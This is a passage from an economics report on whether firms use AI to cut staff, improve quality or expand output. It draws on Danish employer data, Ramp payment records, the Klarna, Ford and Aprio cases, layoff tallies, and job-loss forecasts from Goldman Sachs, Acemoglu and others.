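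Smaller adopters account for the whole gap. They hired less but did not lose employees any faster, so the number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell well below its trend and the workforce grew older. The gap was wider among young university graduates. Adoption did not change wages. Larger adopters moved jobs from exposed to unexposed occupations while their total employment stayed on trend, much like the Copilot customers, which averaged more than 8,000 employees.

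Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because the same strategy may lead a firm both to adopt AI and to hire less. Their method also depends on hiring in 2021 and 2022. Companies that later bought Copilot hired unusually fast in 2021, then slowed down before they could buy it. If small Danish adopters did the same, the researchers projected forward a boom that would have ended anyway, and the firms would have fallen behind their projected paths even without AI. Adopters followed their paths closely before 2023, but this is only partly reassuring because the researchers fitted the paths to those years.

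The larger adopters' steady growth counts against this explanation, because a boom would probably have lifted them too. The direction of the result has also been stable, though its size is much less certain. In a June presentation of the same project, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *Prompting Change* (2026), the gap after two years was about 8 percent, and about 14 percent when the researchers weighted non-adopters to resemble adopters in size and pay.

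Another Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to administrative records. It found no change in earnings or hours through December 2024, either for workers who used chatbots or at the firms that adopted them. This result may be compatible with that of Bonin and colleagues. The gap they measured was about half its later size in December 2024, and a firm can leave a job unfilled without changing the earnings or hours of its existing workers.

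#### How much of an industry's decline comes from adoption

In Denmark, industries that are more exposed to AI have lost employment relative to others. Bonin and colleagues calculate that only about a quarter of this relative loss comes from AI adopters falling behind other firms in their industry. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

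Suppose employment in an industry exposed to AI is 8 percent below its trend, while employment in an unexposed industry is on trend. Half of the exposed industry's workers are at firms that adopted AI, where employment is 10 percent below trend, and half are at firms that did not, where it is 6 percent below. If the adopters had done no worse than the non-adopters, the industry would still be 6 percent below trend, so adoption accounts for 2 of the 8 points.

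The calculation leaves out any harm that AI does to firms that don't use it. If some non-adopters shrank because adopters took their customers, part of the three quarters is also an effect of AI. The same would be true if some firms use AI but don't report it.

AI adoption shows no clear effect on total employment in Denmark, partly because the adopters that shrank are small. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, took this to mean that people who might otherwise have joined these firms had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, reported that she told the newspaper Børsen she would call the result a sign that firms were adapting to AI, not that AI was taking jobs.

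#### Cost-cutting without much profit

Small adopters that hire fewer people for exposed jobs at the same wages appear to be cutting costs. But about half of the adopters in the survey said AI had not yet been profitable, which is hard to reconcile with large savings on labor. Some of these firms may have stopped hiring because they expected savings, as some Copilot customers may have.

The effect also depended on firms' growth. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap appeared among firms with middling or weak growth. This would fit the idea of spare demand if the fast-growing firms had more orders than they could handle. Bonin and colleagues could not test this because the company accounts in their data ended in 2024. Their data also don't show whether customers got better products or services.

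A European Central Bank (ECB) survey found the opposite pattern by size: small firms that invested in AI added staff, while large firms' headcount did not change. Firms that used AI for research and innovation accounted for the growth, whereas those that used it to cut labor costs hired less and laid off more. Differences in why small firms used AI could therefore explain why they grew in one study and shrank in the other, but neither study shows this.

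### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

Payroll records leave out freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses card and bill payments by thousands of customers of Ramp, Stevens's employer, to examine whether firms replaced freelancers with AI. It compares what firms paid seven online labor marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and 2025.

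Stevens included only firms that had used freelance marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022, and sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to those marketplaces. He reasoned that the firms that relied most on freelancers had the most to gain from AI when ChatGPT appeared. If AI replaced freelancers, the group that relied on them most should have the largest fall in marketplace spending and the largest rise in AI spending.

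By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending in the most exposed group had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, while AI's share had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms spent about $0.03 more on AI for every $1 they stopped spending on marketplaces. The figure for the next most exposed group was $0.30, and he thinks the true figure is probably between the two. The $0.03 estimate is approximate, since dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05.

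When marketplaces lose 15 points of a firm's spending and AI gains less than 1, more than 14 points go to something else, so the ratio is not the price at which AI does a freelancer's work. Some of that money may pay for AI in ways Stevens could not observe, such as subscriptions from Google or Microsoft, computing costs, or engineers who build and maintain the systems.

The share can also fall without any replacement. Suppose a new company spends $8,000 of its $10,000 monthly budget on freelancers. If its budget grows to $40,000 over three years and it still spends $8,000 on freelancers, their share drops from 80 percent to 20. Stevens selected firms that spent an unusually large share on freelancers, and that share is likely to fall over time in the same way. He also notes that the most exposed firms had spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021, so their spending was already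 falling before ChatGPT.

Some of the decline is real. Total spending on the marketplaces had begun to shrink by the third quarter of 2024, and more than half of the firms that used them in the spring of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. But firms often stop using freelancers when a project ends, and the records don't go back far enough to show how many stopped over a similar period before ChatGPT.

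If firms really are replacing freelancers with AI, this is the closest of the three cases to pure cost-cutting. Each freelance job has its own description and price, so it is easy to separate from other work, and a firm can end the arrangement without dismissing anyone. But payments don't show what the firm got. A company that cancels a $500 illustration and pays $15 for an AI subscription may now have a similar picture, a worse one or many pictures.

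The firm can also spend the $485 on other workers. In a later study using the same payment data, Kharazian and colleagues, including Stevens, found that firms that spent heavily on AI added employees. They point out that the earlier paper covers only one kind of spending. A firm could stop hiring freelancers and take on employees at the same time, so a fall in marketplace spending doesn't necessarily mean that the firm uses less labor.

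### Why hiring slows first

In both the American and the Danish data, firms adjusted mainly by hiring less. A firm that needs fewer people can often wait for employees to leave. At the companies in the Copilot study, about 1.9 percent of all employees left each month before Copilot, so at that rate a company that hired nobody would lose about a fifth of its staff within a year.

Suppose the support department with 100 agents finds that AI lets 85 do the work, and two agents leave every month. If it stops hiring, it reaches 85 in about eight months without layoffs. If it instead hires 29 percent fewer people than before, it shrinks by about 0.6 agents a month, so it takes more than two years to reach 85 and still has 93 agents after one year. An outsider who looked at the payroll at that point might conclude that the firm had kept nearly everyone and was using most of the saved time to improve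 its answers, when it was less than halfway through a cost cut.

In the meantime, the remaining agents have more time than the tickets require, and they may use some of it to give better answers. The share of saved time that goes to quality (θ) can therefore start high and fall as people leave, even if the firm never intended to improve its service.

British firms in the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues also expected about two thirds of their job reductions to come from slower hiring and the rest from redundancies, AI News reported. Raymond and Dillon cite research finding that robots in Germany hurt young people entering the labor market, while automation in the Netherlands displaced workers who already had jobs. Their own results are closer to the German pattern.

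When firms respond to AI by hiring more slowly, this hurts people looking for their first job. It may also hurt workers who keep their jobs, because fewer openings elsewhere give them less power to negotiate a raise.

### Rival firms

None of these comparisons measures the effect on total employment, because the comparison firms compete with adopters for workers and customers. Suppose two Danish firms each have 100 employees and would have stayed that size without AI. One adopts AI and hires five fewer people, and the other hires those five. The adopter now has 95 employees and the other has 105, so a researcher would measure a gap of about 10 percent. But the adopter shrank by only 5 percent, and the two firms together employ as many people as before.

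Business stealing can bias the result the other way. If the other firm loses sales to the adopter and also hires less, the gap between them shrinks while total employment falls. Raymond and Dillon mention both possibilities but can't measure either.

### Older tools and short horizons

The Copilot data end in June 2025, and the estimates cover only the first year after a review. During most of that period, Copilot mainly completed code that a developer was already writing. Enterprise versions of rival products that can carry out a whole programming task, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, became available only after the data ended. SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real problems in software projects. The best models solved under 5 percent of the problems when the test appeared in 2023 and nearly 80 percent by early 2026.

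The Danish firms adopted AI in 2023 and probably replaced their first chatbots with better ones, so their results mix several generations of tools. The gap widened steadily through late 2025, but the data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more time to adjust. Denmark will also be harder to study in future because the firms that still don't use AI are becoming too unusual to serve as a comparison. Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59 percent of firms use AI, up from 15 percent in 2023.

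Hiring of experienced programmers could fall, as it has for junior ones, if better tools take over the designing, checking and integrating of code that older versions left to people. But better tools could also lower the cost of software enough for firms to commission much more of it. Raymond and Dillon think smaller and younger firms, which their sample excludes, may be quicker to expand in this way. They also note that companies that cut entry-level hiring may eventually run short of the experienced engineers they now prefer, because today's junior programmers become the senior ones of the future.

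## Why firms choose one use or the other

Companies that bought Copilot and small Danish firms that adopted AI hired fewer people, but payroll records don't show what their managers were trying to achieve. Interviews and company histories give some of the reasons, but they cover too few firms to show how common each choice is, and the facts usually come from the executives who made the decisions.

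### The Belfer Center interviews

Schatsky (2026), in *The AI Value Levers*, reports on 30 interviews he conducted for Harvard's Belfer Center with executives in fields such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and travel. They discussed 22 generative AI applications that the executives believed had helped their business. Schatsky sorted the benefits into "value levers," and one application could use several.

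| Way of gaining value | Share of the 22 applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower labor intensity (less human effort per unit) | 91% | AI drafts documents that medical writers used to write |
| Shorter time from start to finish | 64% | Analysts complete company valuations sooner |
| Better quality | 41% | Clinical documents contain fewer errors |
| Scalability (more output without a matching rise in inputs) | 36% | A small investment firm screens hundreds of pitches a month |
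| New products or abilities | 36% | A sales software company adds automatic summaries of deals |
| Better decisions | 9% | Advisers research an acquisition more thoroughly |

One executive also mentioned lower risk.

Labor intensity is labor per unit (h), so AI reduced h in 20 of the 22 applications. Schatsky points out that this doesn't mean 20 firms cut jobs. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which, depending on the department, 12 to 22 percent of respondents had reduced headcount because of AI and 5 to 15 percent had increased it.

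Schatsky concludes that companies focus too much on reducing labor. His interviews only weakly support this, because a firm that wants to grow without hiring also lowers its labor per unit of output. He found the executives through his own professional network, asked only about applications they considered successful, and did not discuss costs or savings. He had only 22 applications, so one application changes a share by almost five percentage points.

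In the Census Bureau's survey of AI users in 2016–18, process quality came well ahead of automation, the reverse of Schatsky's order. Both results can be true because the survey counted firms' reasons for using AI, while Schatsky counted what each application did. An insurer that bought AI to catch mistakes in claim forms would cite quality in the survey, and Schatsky would also record lower labor intensity if clerks had less to correct. Only two of his 22 applications did not reduce labor, so at least seven of his nine quality applications must have done so.

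The technology also changed between the two studies. A model that predicts which machine will fail may not replace anyone's work, but a language model that drafts a report nearly always does work a person used to do. Neither study measured what firms did with the hours they saved.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. Investors valued it at $45.6 billion in 2021 and later at $6.7 billion (The Independent, *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers*, 2025). It began 2023 with steep losses. A year later it was close to a profit and reportedly considering a stock market listing (Fortune, 2024).

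Klarna (2024) announced in February that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

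These figures suggest that the assistant took mostly simple inquiries, because 700 agents working 160 hours a month would have under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Agents can handle several chats at once, which may partly explain the short time per chat. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the help documents and quickly passed him to a person. A satisfaction score averaged over easy chats is a poor measure of service to customers with hard problems.

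Klarna also stopped replacing employees who left. Its headcount fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, and average pay rose by nearly 60 percent, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. These figures imply that payroll fell by only about a sixth. Part of the rise in average pay may be due to lower-paid employees leaving.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had lowered quality. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna then took on two freelance support agents in a pilot program that let them choose their own hours and work remotely. A spokesperson said Klarna still wasn't replacing other employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the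 new arrangement would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors. Later that month he said that Klarna was not backing away from AI in customer service, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

The assistant's share of the work kept growing, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew faster, by 27 percent, so this spending fell from about 6.2 to 5.6 percent of revenue. But the number of customers grew by only 8 percent, so spending per customer rose about 5 percent. This increase is consistent with some reinvestment in service, although exchange rates or other operating costs could also explain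 it.

In November 2026, Klarna gave a first group of users a new AI assistant for shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue had risen 12 percent and its net loss had shrunk, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Judging by the numbers, Klarna made a lasting cost cut, found that it had gone too far for some customers, and added back a small amount of human service. Journalists often say instead that Klarna replaced people with AI and then changed its mind.

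### Firms that kept or added staff

To improve its cars, Ford added experienced people rather than using time that AI had saved. Bussewitz (2026) reported in late October, in *What to consider if a company ... wants you back*, that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. The 350 includes promotions, so Ford added fewer jobs than that, perhaps far fewer. Ford still credited both AI and its engineers' expertise for its quality gains. The company found that it needed more skilled labor as well as the software to get the quality it wanted.

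Drug companies write long clinical documents and regulatory filings, and AI has made this much faster. Gilead Sciences is developing its own drafting system and expects its medical writers to spend the saved time working with other teams. One employee is training them in the soft skills this requires. This plan is a quality-augmenting use of AI, but Schatsky's June account describes Gilead's expectations before the system was finished.

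Novo Nordisk's writers have already used the time they saved to take over work that the company used to send to specialized agencies. Novo Nordisk's payroll would show stable employment, but the agencies lost the work, so the overall effect on employment is closer to that of a cost-cutting use. Klarna's assistant may have had a similar effect on contractors.

Aprio, an accounting and consulting firm, chose the output-expanding use. It is investing $300 million in AI over five years, and its chief digital officer told Schatsky that the program frees about 20,000 hours every four months, roughly what 30 full-time employees work in that time. Aprio grew by 16 percent in a year, not counting more than a dozen acquisitions. It intends to keep growing without adding people, so its use of AI preserves existing jobs but reduces the number of new ones.

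### Layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, or 5 percent of the total. By February 2026, it had counted another 12,304 that year, or 8 percent. Schatsky, who reports these figures, notes that most of the 2025 cuts were in the technology industry, which may have overhired during the pandemic.

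Employers who cite AI when they cut jobs can mean different things. At Klarna, software had already taken over a large share of customer service chats. At Block, Jack Dorsey wrote that he could have cut staff gradually but preferred to act at once, so he was at least partly counting on savings that had not yet arrived. Meta was eliminating roughly 8,000 jobs while chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke of a trade-off between paying for AI and paying for staff, according to Black Enterprise. A Meta employee could therefore lose a job to AI spending even if AI could do none of that employee's tasks.

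Some employers may also leave AI out of their explanations. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports on a Resume Genius survey of 1,000 Americans laid off in the past two years. In the survey, 53 percent believed AI had played a part, including 22 percent who said their employer had confirmed it. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Fortune (2026) that it had been "notoriously hard" to establish how far AI was driving layoffs.

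#### Mark Ma's study

Mark Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, describes a study of this question in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. They combined these with company accounts and millions of reviews by employees on Glassdoor.

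Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI rose together over those five years. Ma thinks managers deliberately cut staff to show a return on their AI spending. Both could also have risen because AI became more prominent. A company that has just invested in AI can also blame it for layoffs it would have made anyway.

Some companies laid people off to free up money for AI before they had invested in it, so AI can't already have been doing those workers' jobs.

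Ma and his colleagues found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity. If that is right, a layoff based on such optimism is weak evidence that labor per unit of output has fallen. Productivity did correlate with how positively employees wrote about AI. Ma concludes that layoffs make workers fear AI, and that this fear cancels part of the gain. But the causation could also run the other way, since employees may write more positively about AI at firms where the tools work well.

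Layoffs attributed to AI could be genuine even though nine in ten executives in the largest international survey had seen no effect of AI on productivity. The 55,000 such cuts in 2025 amount to about one American job in 3,000, so the remaining tenth of firms could account for all of them.

#### Reversed layoffs

A firm that rehires for the same work probably overestimated what AI could do. It's unclear how often this happens. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester, which says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI and expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs. Forrester expects many of the new jobs to be abroad or at lower pay. In such cases, people still do the work, and labor per unit of output hasn't fallen. The firm has cut its costs by paying less per hour, not by replacing labor with AI.

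Workers' reports are harder to interpret. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports a survey by the assessment company SHL in which nearly 20 percent of American workers whom AI had replaced said their old employer had asked them back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) instead gives the figure as a share of all workers in the American sample. Nationwide, that share would be some 30 million people, which cannot be reconciled with Challenger's count. If Hong's reading is correct, the percentage is based only on however many of the 1,029 American respondents had lost a job to AI.

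### Which reasons the evidence supports

The best-supported explanation is the *business function* in which a firm uses AI. Firms often treat their departments differently, even though the same executives, owners and labor laws apply to all of them. Fortune reported that Klarna's 2024 hiring changes were bad news for everyone except engineers. French firms cut jobs slightly where they used AI for administration and added them where they used it for security. American finance chiefs expected AI to replace clerks far more often than managers or engineers.

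The business function where a firm uses AI may matter mainly because of what customers pay for. Few customers choose Klarna for its support chats, but Ford's buyers do notice a defective car. Drafting clinical documents is internal work, but a mistake in one can be costly for a drug company, which gives Gilead a reason to keep its writers.

*Unmet demand* fits the cases well, although the evidence comes mostly from executives' own accounts. Aprio gets more work than its present staff could handle without AI. Rob Roy, a small communications consultancy, told Schatsky that AI lets it accept urgent projects it might have refused before. An executive at Altana, which makes supply-chain software, said customers always want more features and repairs than its programmers can deliver. The Danish records also fit this explanation, since the fastest-growing small adopters kept pace with firms that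 did not use AI.

Growth alone doesn't protect jobs. Klarna's revenue grew by more than half between 2022 and 2025 while its staff shrank by almost half, so its revenue per employee tripled. Unmet demand keeps people in work only if customers want more of something that people still produce.

One factor is *whether a firm can measure quality*, and Siemiatkowski's statement that Klarna gave cost too much weight is unusually direct evidence for it. Savings and handling times are easy to measure. L'Oréal's AI tools cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), and the company could use that time in any of the three ways. Better advice has no equally simple measure. Klarna did measure satisfaction, but a good average score did not prevent the problem, so a poor measure of quality may be no better than none.

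Schatsky adds a reason why the measurement problem would push firms toward cost-cutting. Research on information technology from 2013, which doesn't cover generative AI, found that when finance managers sit on the committees that approve spending, companies justify projects at least partly by cost savings, even if they expect other benefits. None of the cases compares firms that measure quality well with firms that don't, so the general claim still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

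*Pressure from investors* is a plausible reason but hard to demonstrate. Klarna froze hiring after its valuation collapsed and while it was preparing to go public, and Block's shares jumped when it announced its layoffs. But Ma and his colleagues found that the average share price reaction to layoffs attributed to AI was close to zero, and that for more than half of the announcements it was negative or close to zero. Managers may still cut jobs because they expect a reward, and they may be wrong about the return. A Gartner study that Fortune (2026) reported in May found nearly equal rates of staff cuts at firms with high and low returns from AI.

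Pressure from investors and boards can also lead to new product features. Predii, which makes software for car repair shops, spent a year training an AI search tool for spare parts because customers wanted AI features, sometimes because their own boards were pushing for them.

*Dismissal costs* may affect the choice, but the support for this is almost entirely theoretical. If layoffs are expensive, a firm should wait for people to leave and meanwhile use their spare time for better work. Klarna, based in Sweden, shrank through departures, while Block, an American company, cut thousands of jobs at once. Swedish employment law may explain the difference, but so may the two chief executives' preferences. There is a stronger hint that firms may cut spending on outsiders first. The freelance payments suggested this, and Novo Nordisk took work back from agencies instead of reducing its own staff.

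Taxes could have a similar effect. Schatsky cites an argument by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson that the American tax code taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to automate the work. A 2025 law increased the difference by letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of AI hardware and domestic software development. The tax difference gives every American firm a reason to prefer cost-cutting, so it can't explain why Aprio and Block chose differently.

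## How exposure-based forecasts turn tasks into job losses

Because forecasters can't ask every firm about its customers, investors and dismissal costs, most start from a list of tasks that AI could speed up and convert it into a number of jobs. To do this, they have to assume how firms will use the saved time.

### From task ratings to an exposure score

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford made the most famous early estimate in 2013. They rated some occupations by hand, trained software to rate the rest, and concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over the next "decade or two." According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the country had 17 million more jobs a decade later. That doesn't quite refute their estimate, because they assessed what machines might become able to do and did not try to count new jobs. But many people read the 47 percent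 as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast was wrong.

Newer scores rate tasks, because few jobs consist entirely of work that a machine can do. Eloundou and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, the government database that also supplied the task descriptions for the chaining study.
2. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 model labeled the tasks. A task has *direct exposure* if a chat model alone could at least halve the time it takes. It has *exposure with added software* if the model alone could not, but a tool built on top of it could. It has no exposure if AI would save little time or make the result worse.
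3. They averaged the labels over each occupation's tasks, giving the tasks that O\*NET calls core twice the weight of the supplemental ones.

Suppose a support agent's job has three tasks:

| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies (core) | 0.4 | Direct exposure |
| Looking up accounts and issuing refunds (core) | 0.4 | Exposure with added software |
| Coaching new colleagues (supplemental) | 0.2 | No exposure |

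If only direct exposure counts, the job scores 0.4. If tasks that need added software count half, the version the researchers mostly use, it scores 0.6, and if they count in full it scores 0.8. In the lowest version, 3 percent of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, compared with 19 percent in the middle version and 49 percent in the highest. The gap between 3 and 49 percent comes mostly from counting tasks that depend on software nobody had built when the raters did their work.

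The score also leaves out how much time a worker spends on each task, so an agent who coaches colleagues for half the week gets the same 0.6 as one who does it for an hour. It doesn't account for how much a task matters to the job either, which is how barbers came out with reasonably high exposure. The human raters knew OpenAI's models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and they and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of the labels in the middle version.

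Eloundou and colleagues don't present any of these shares as a prediction of job losses, and they don't forecast when firms will adopt the technology. They also doubt that an occupation always breaks down into separate tasks, and write that if most work doesn't, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

### What forecasters do with the saved time

#### Goldman Sachs

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have revised their forecast several times while keeping its main input the same. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours, Fortune (2026) reported in January. They expected AI to raise labor productivity by 15 percent once firms had fully adopted it, and concluded from the history of earlier technologies that 6 to 7 percent of workers would lose their jobs. Under other assumptions, that share ranged from 3 to 14 percent, according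 to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025).

The 15 percent gain in output per hour already includes a judgment about how much time AI saves. With that gain, the same output takes 13 percent fewer hours, about half of the 25 percent that AI could in principle automate.

By June 2026 Briggs had raised his estimate of displaced workers to about 9 percent, or 15 million people, without changing his estimate of 15 percent productivity growth. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) explains that he had switched from the stock of unemployed workers, which leaves out anyone who loses a job and quickly finds another, to the flow of workers out of their jobs. In past data, each 1 percent of technology-driven productivity growth raised the job destruction rate by 0.5 to 0.6 points over the following two years. At 0.6 points, 15 percent growth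 gives 9 points.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs added a further 3 percent in October for slower hiring. This too comes from a historical ratio. 赵 (Zhao), in a Chinese account of the note, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, writes that each 1 percent of productivity growth lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points.

Briggs's figure of 15 million counts people who have to leave a position over about ten years, or 1.5 million a year, not a net loss of jobs. The American economy creates around 30 million jobs a year, and Briggs says in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* that a 5 percent faster pace, or 1.5 million more jobs a year, would absorb everyone displaced. He therefore expects no net job loss in the long run, which a headline that reports only the 9 percent leaves out.

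Goldman's economists do not choose a value for the quality share of saved time (θ). Their ratio of 0.6 is an average over what employers did with earlier productivity gains, including cuts, expansion and better products. It will hold for AI only if firms divide the gains among these uses in about the same way.

One of the bank's smaller estimates does assume that firms use AI purely to cut costs, with no extra sales. If firms everywhere adopted the current uses of AI and cut employment in proportion to the efficiency gains, 2.5 percent of American jobs would be at risk. The number is low only because it covers what AI was already doing in 2025.

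#### Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton model

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses exposure scores to forecast output. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects a tenth of the economy's tasks and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 1.5 percent. Acemoglu estimates a gain of well under 1 percent over ten years from his own inputs.

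Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method with larger inputs. Using the task classification by Eloundou and colleagues, it counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and 42 percent of jobs meet that threshold. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the forecast then narrows this to about 10 percent of GDP in the short run and assumes that current tools cut labor costs by an average of 25 percent, possibly rising to 40 percent. If labor is about 60 percent of cost, 10 percent times 25 percent times 0.6 gives 1.5 percent. The full model, which also accounts for adoption and shifts between sectors, likewise projects that GDP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

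In these calculations, saved time lowers costs and lower costs raise output, so no one stays out of work. A firm that used the time to give customers better answers would add nothing to the total unless the improvement showed up as a cost saving. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the result depends on lower costs leading to more output. Lower costs could instead just move income from one group to another, for example from workers to shareholders.

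In the Goldman podcast, Acemoglu said he expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years, and larger losses over 10 to 15 years if developers keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that complements them. He thinks current models are not yet good at complementing workers, outside a few fields. His job forecast doesn't come from the formula.

#### Adding demand

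In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) calls exposure alone "too blunt" to show which jobs will face disruption soon. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions the law requires a person to certify each transcript. Richmond therefore also asks whether the work needs a human for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether customers would buy much more of it if the price fell.

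| Group | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| Higher automation risk in the short term | 18% |
| Will reorganize, possibly with fewer workers | 24% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 46% |

This comes closer than the other forecasts to the identity L = Q × h, because it lets both labor per unit (h) and quantity (Q) change. But the demand elasticities are rough. Richmond asked a language model how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if its price fell by 10 percent. The model's estimate for teachers was 0.3 to 0.45, while Richmond cites a study of Wisconsin teachers that found 0.72. Richmond describes the estimates as proxies and the four groups as a map of pressure, not a forecast of job losses.

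The question to the language model also specified that quality stays the same. Firms in this framework can therefore pass on savings as lower prices but can't use them to improve the product. Richmond acknowledges that AI may also change quality, speed and customization, and that the framework only partly captures the resulting shifts in demand.

#### Keeping the time inside the job

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, assume nearly the opposite of the proportional cut. In their model, a worker must do every task in an occupation, and when AI takes over one, the worker spends the freed time on the others. They use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to decide which tasks AI takes over.

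Freund and Mann forecast pay. They predict that office workers who are best at processing information will lose their advantage, move to other occupations and earn less, while colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work will stay and earn more. Both groups start with the same exposure score. Freund and Mann conclude that exposure indicates potential for change and that a forecaster needs a model to turn it into wages. Their model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they can't use it to forecast how many workers customers will pay for.

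| Forecast | What the saved time becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2025, current uses of AI | Fewer workers, in proportion | 2.5% of US jobs at risk |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026, full adoption | The mixture that followed earlier technologies | Up to 9% displaced, another 3% from slower hiring |
| Penn Wharton, using Acemoglu's method | More output | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Richmond | Lower prices, and more sales where demand is elastic | 18% of jobs at higher risk, 12% could grow |
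| Freund and Mann | More time for the job's other tasks | Gains and losses in pay |

### One forecast, reworked

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers. AI can help with half of their hours and saves 40 percent of the time on those hours. The simple forecast multiplies half by 40 percent and predicts 20 percent fewer jobs, a loss of 20,000. Three further assumptions reduce the predicted loss to about a ninth of that.

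| Assumption added | Jobs lost | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of hours exposed, 40 percent of that time saved | 20% | 20,000 |
| Only firms that employ 32 percent of workers use AI | 6.4% | 6,400 |
| Those firms spend half of the saved time on quality | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| Lower prices bring in sales that offset 30 percent of the remaining loss | 2.2% | 2,240 |

Some of these inputs have better support than others. The 40 percent saving is what the Penn Wharton forecast allows for as tools improve. With the 25 percent it assumes for today's tools, the last figure would be 1.4 percent. The 32 percent adoption figure, from the Census Bureau and weighted by employment, overstates current use because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI in a single business function. Neil Thompson of MIT, who also spoke on the Goldman podcast, says that before a capable model can change a job, the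 firm must give the AI all the information the task requires, such as private medical records, and the finished system must cost less than it saves.

The formula for one firm gives the 30 percent offset when labor is 60 percent of cost, customers receive the whole saving, and the demand elasticity is 0.5. Economists have estimated elasticities for many products, so a forecaster can at least look for a reasonable range.

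No comparable evidence exists for the quality share of saved time. One half is a guess, and other guesses give very different forecasts:

| Quality share of saved time (θ) | Jobs lost with 32 percent adoption | Jobs lost with full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving θ from 0 to 1 changes the forecast by 4.5 points at current adoption and by 14 points at full adoption, so the unknown value of θ will matter more as more firms use AI.

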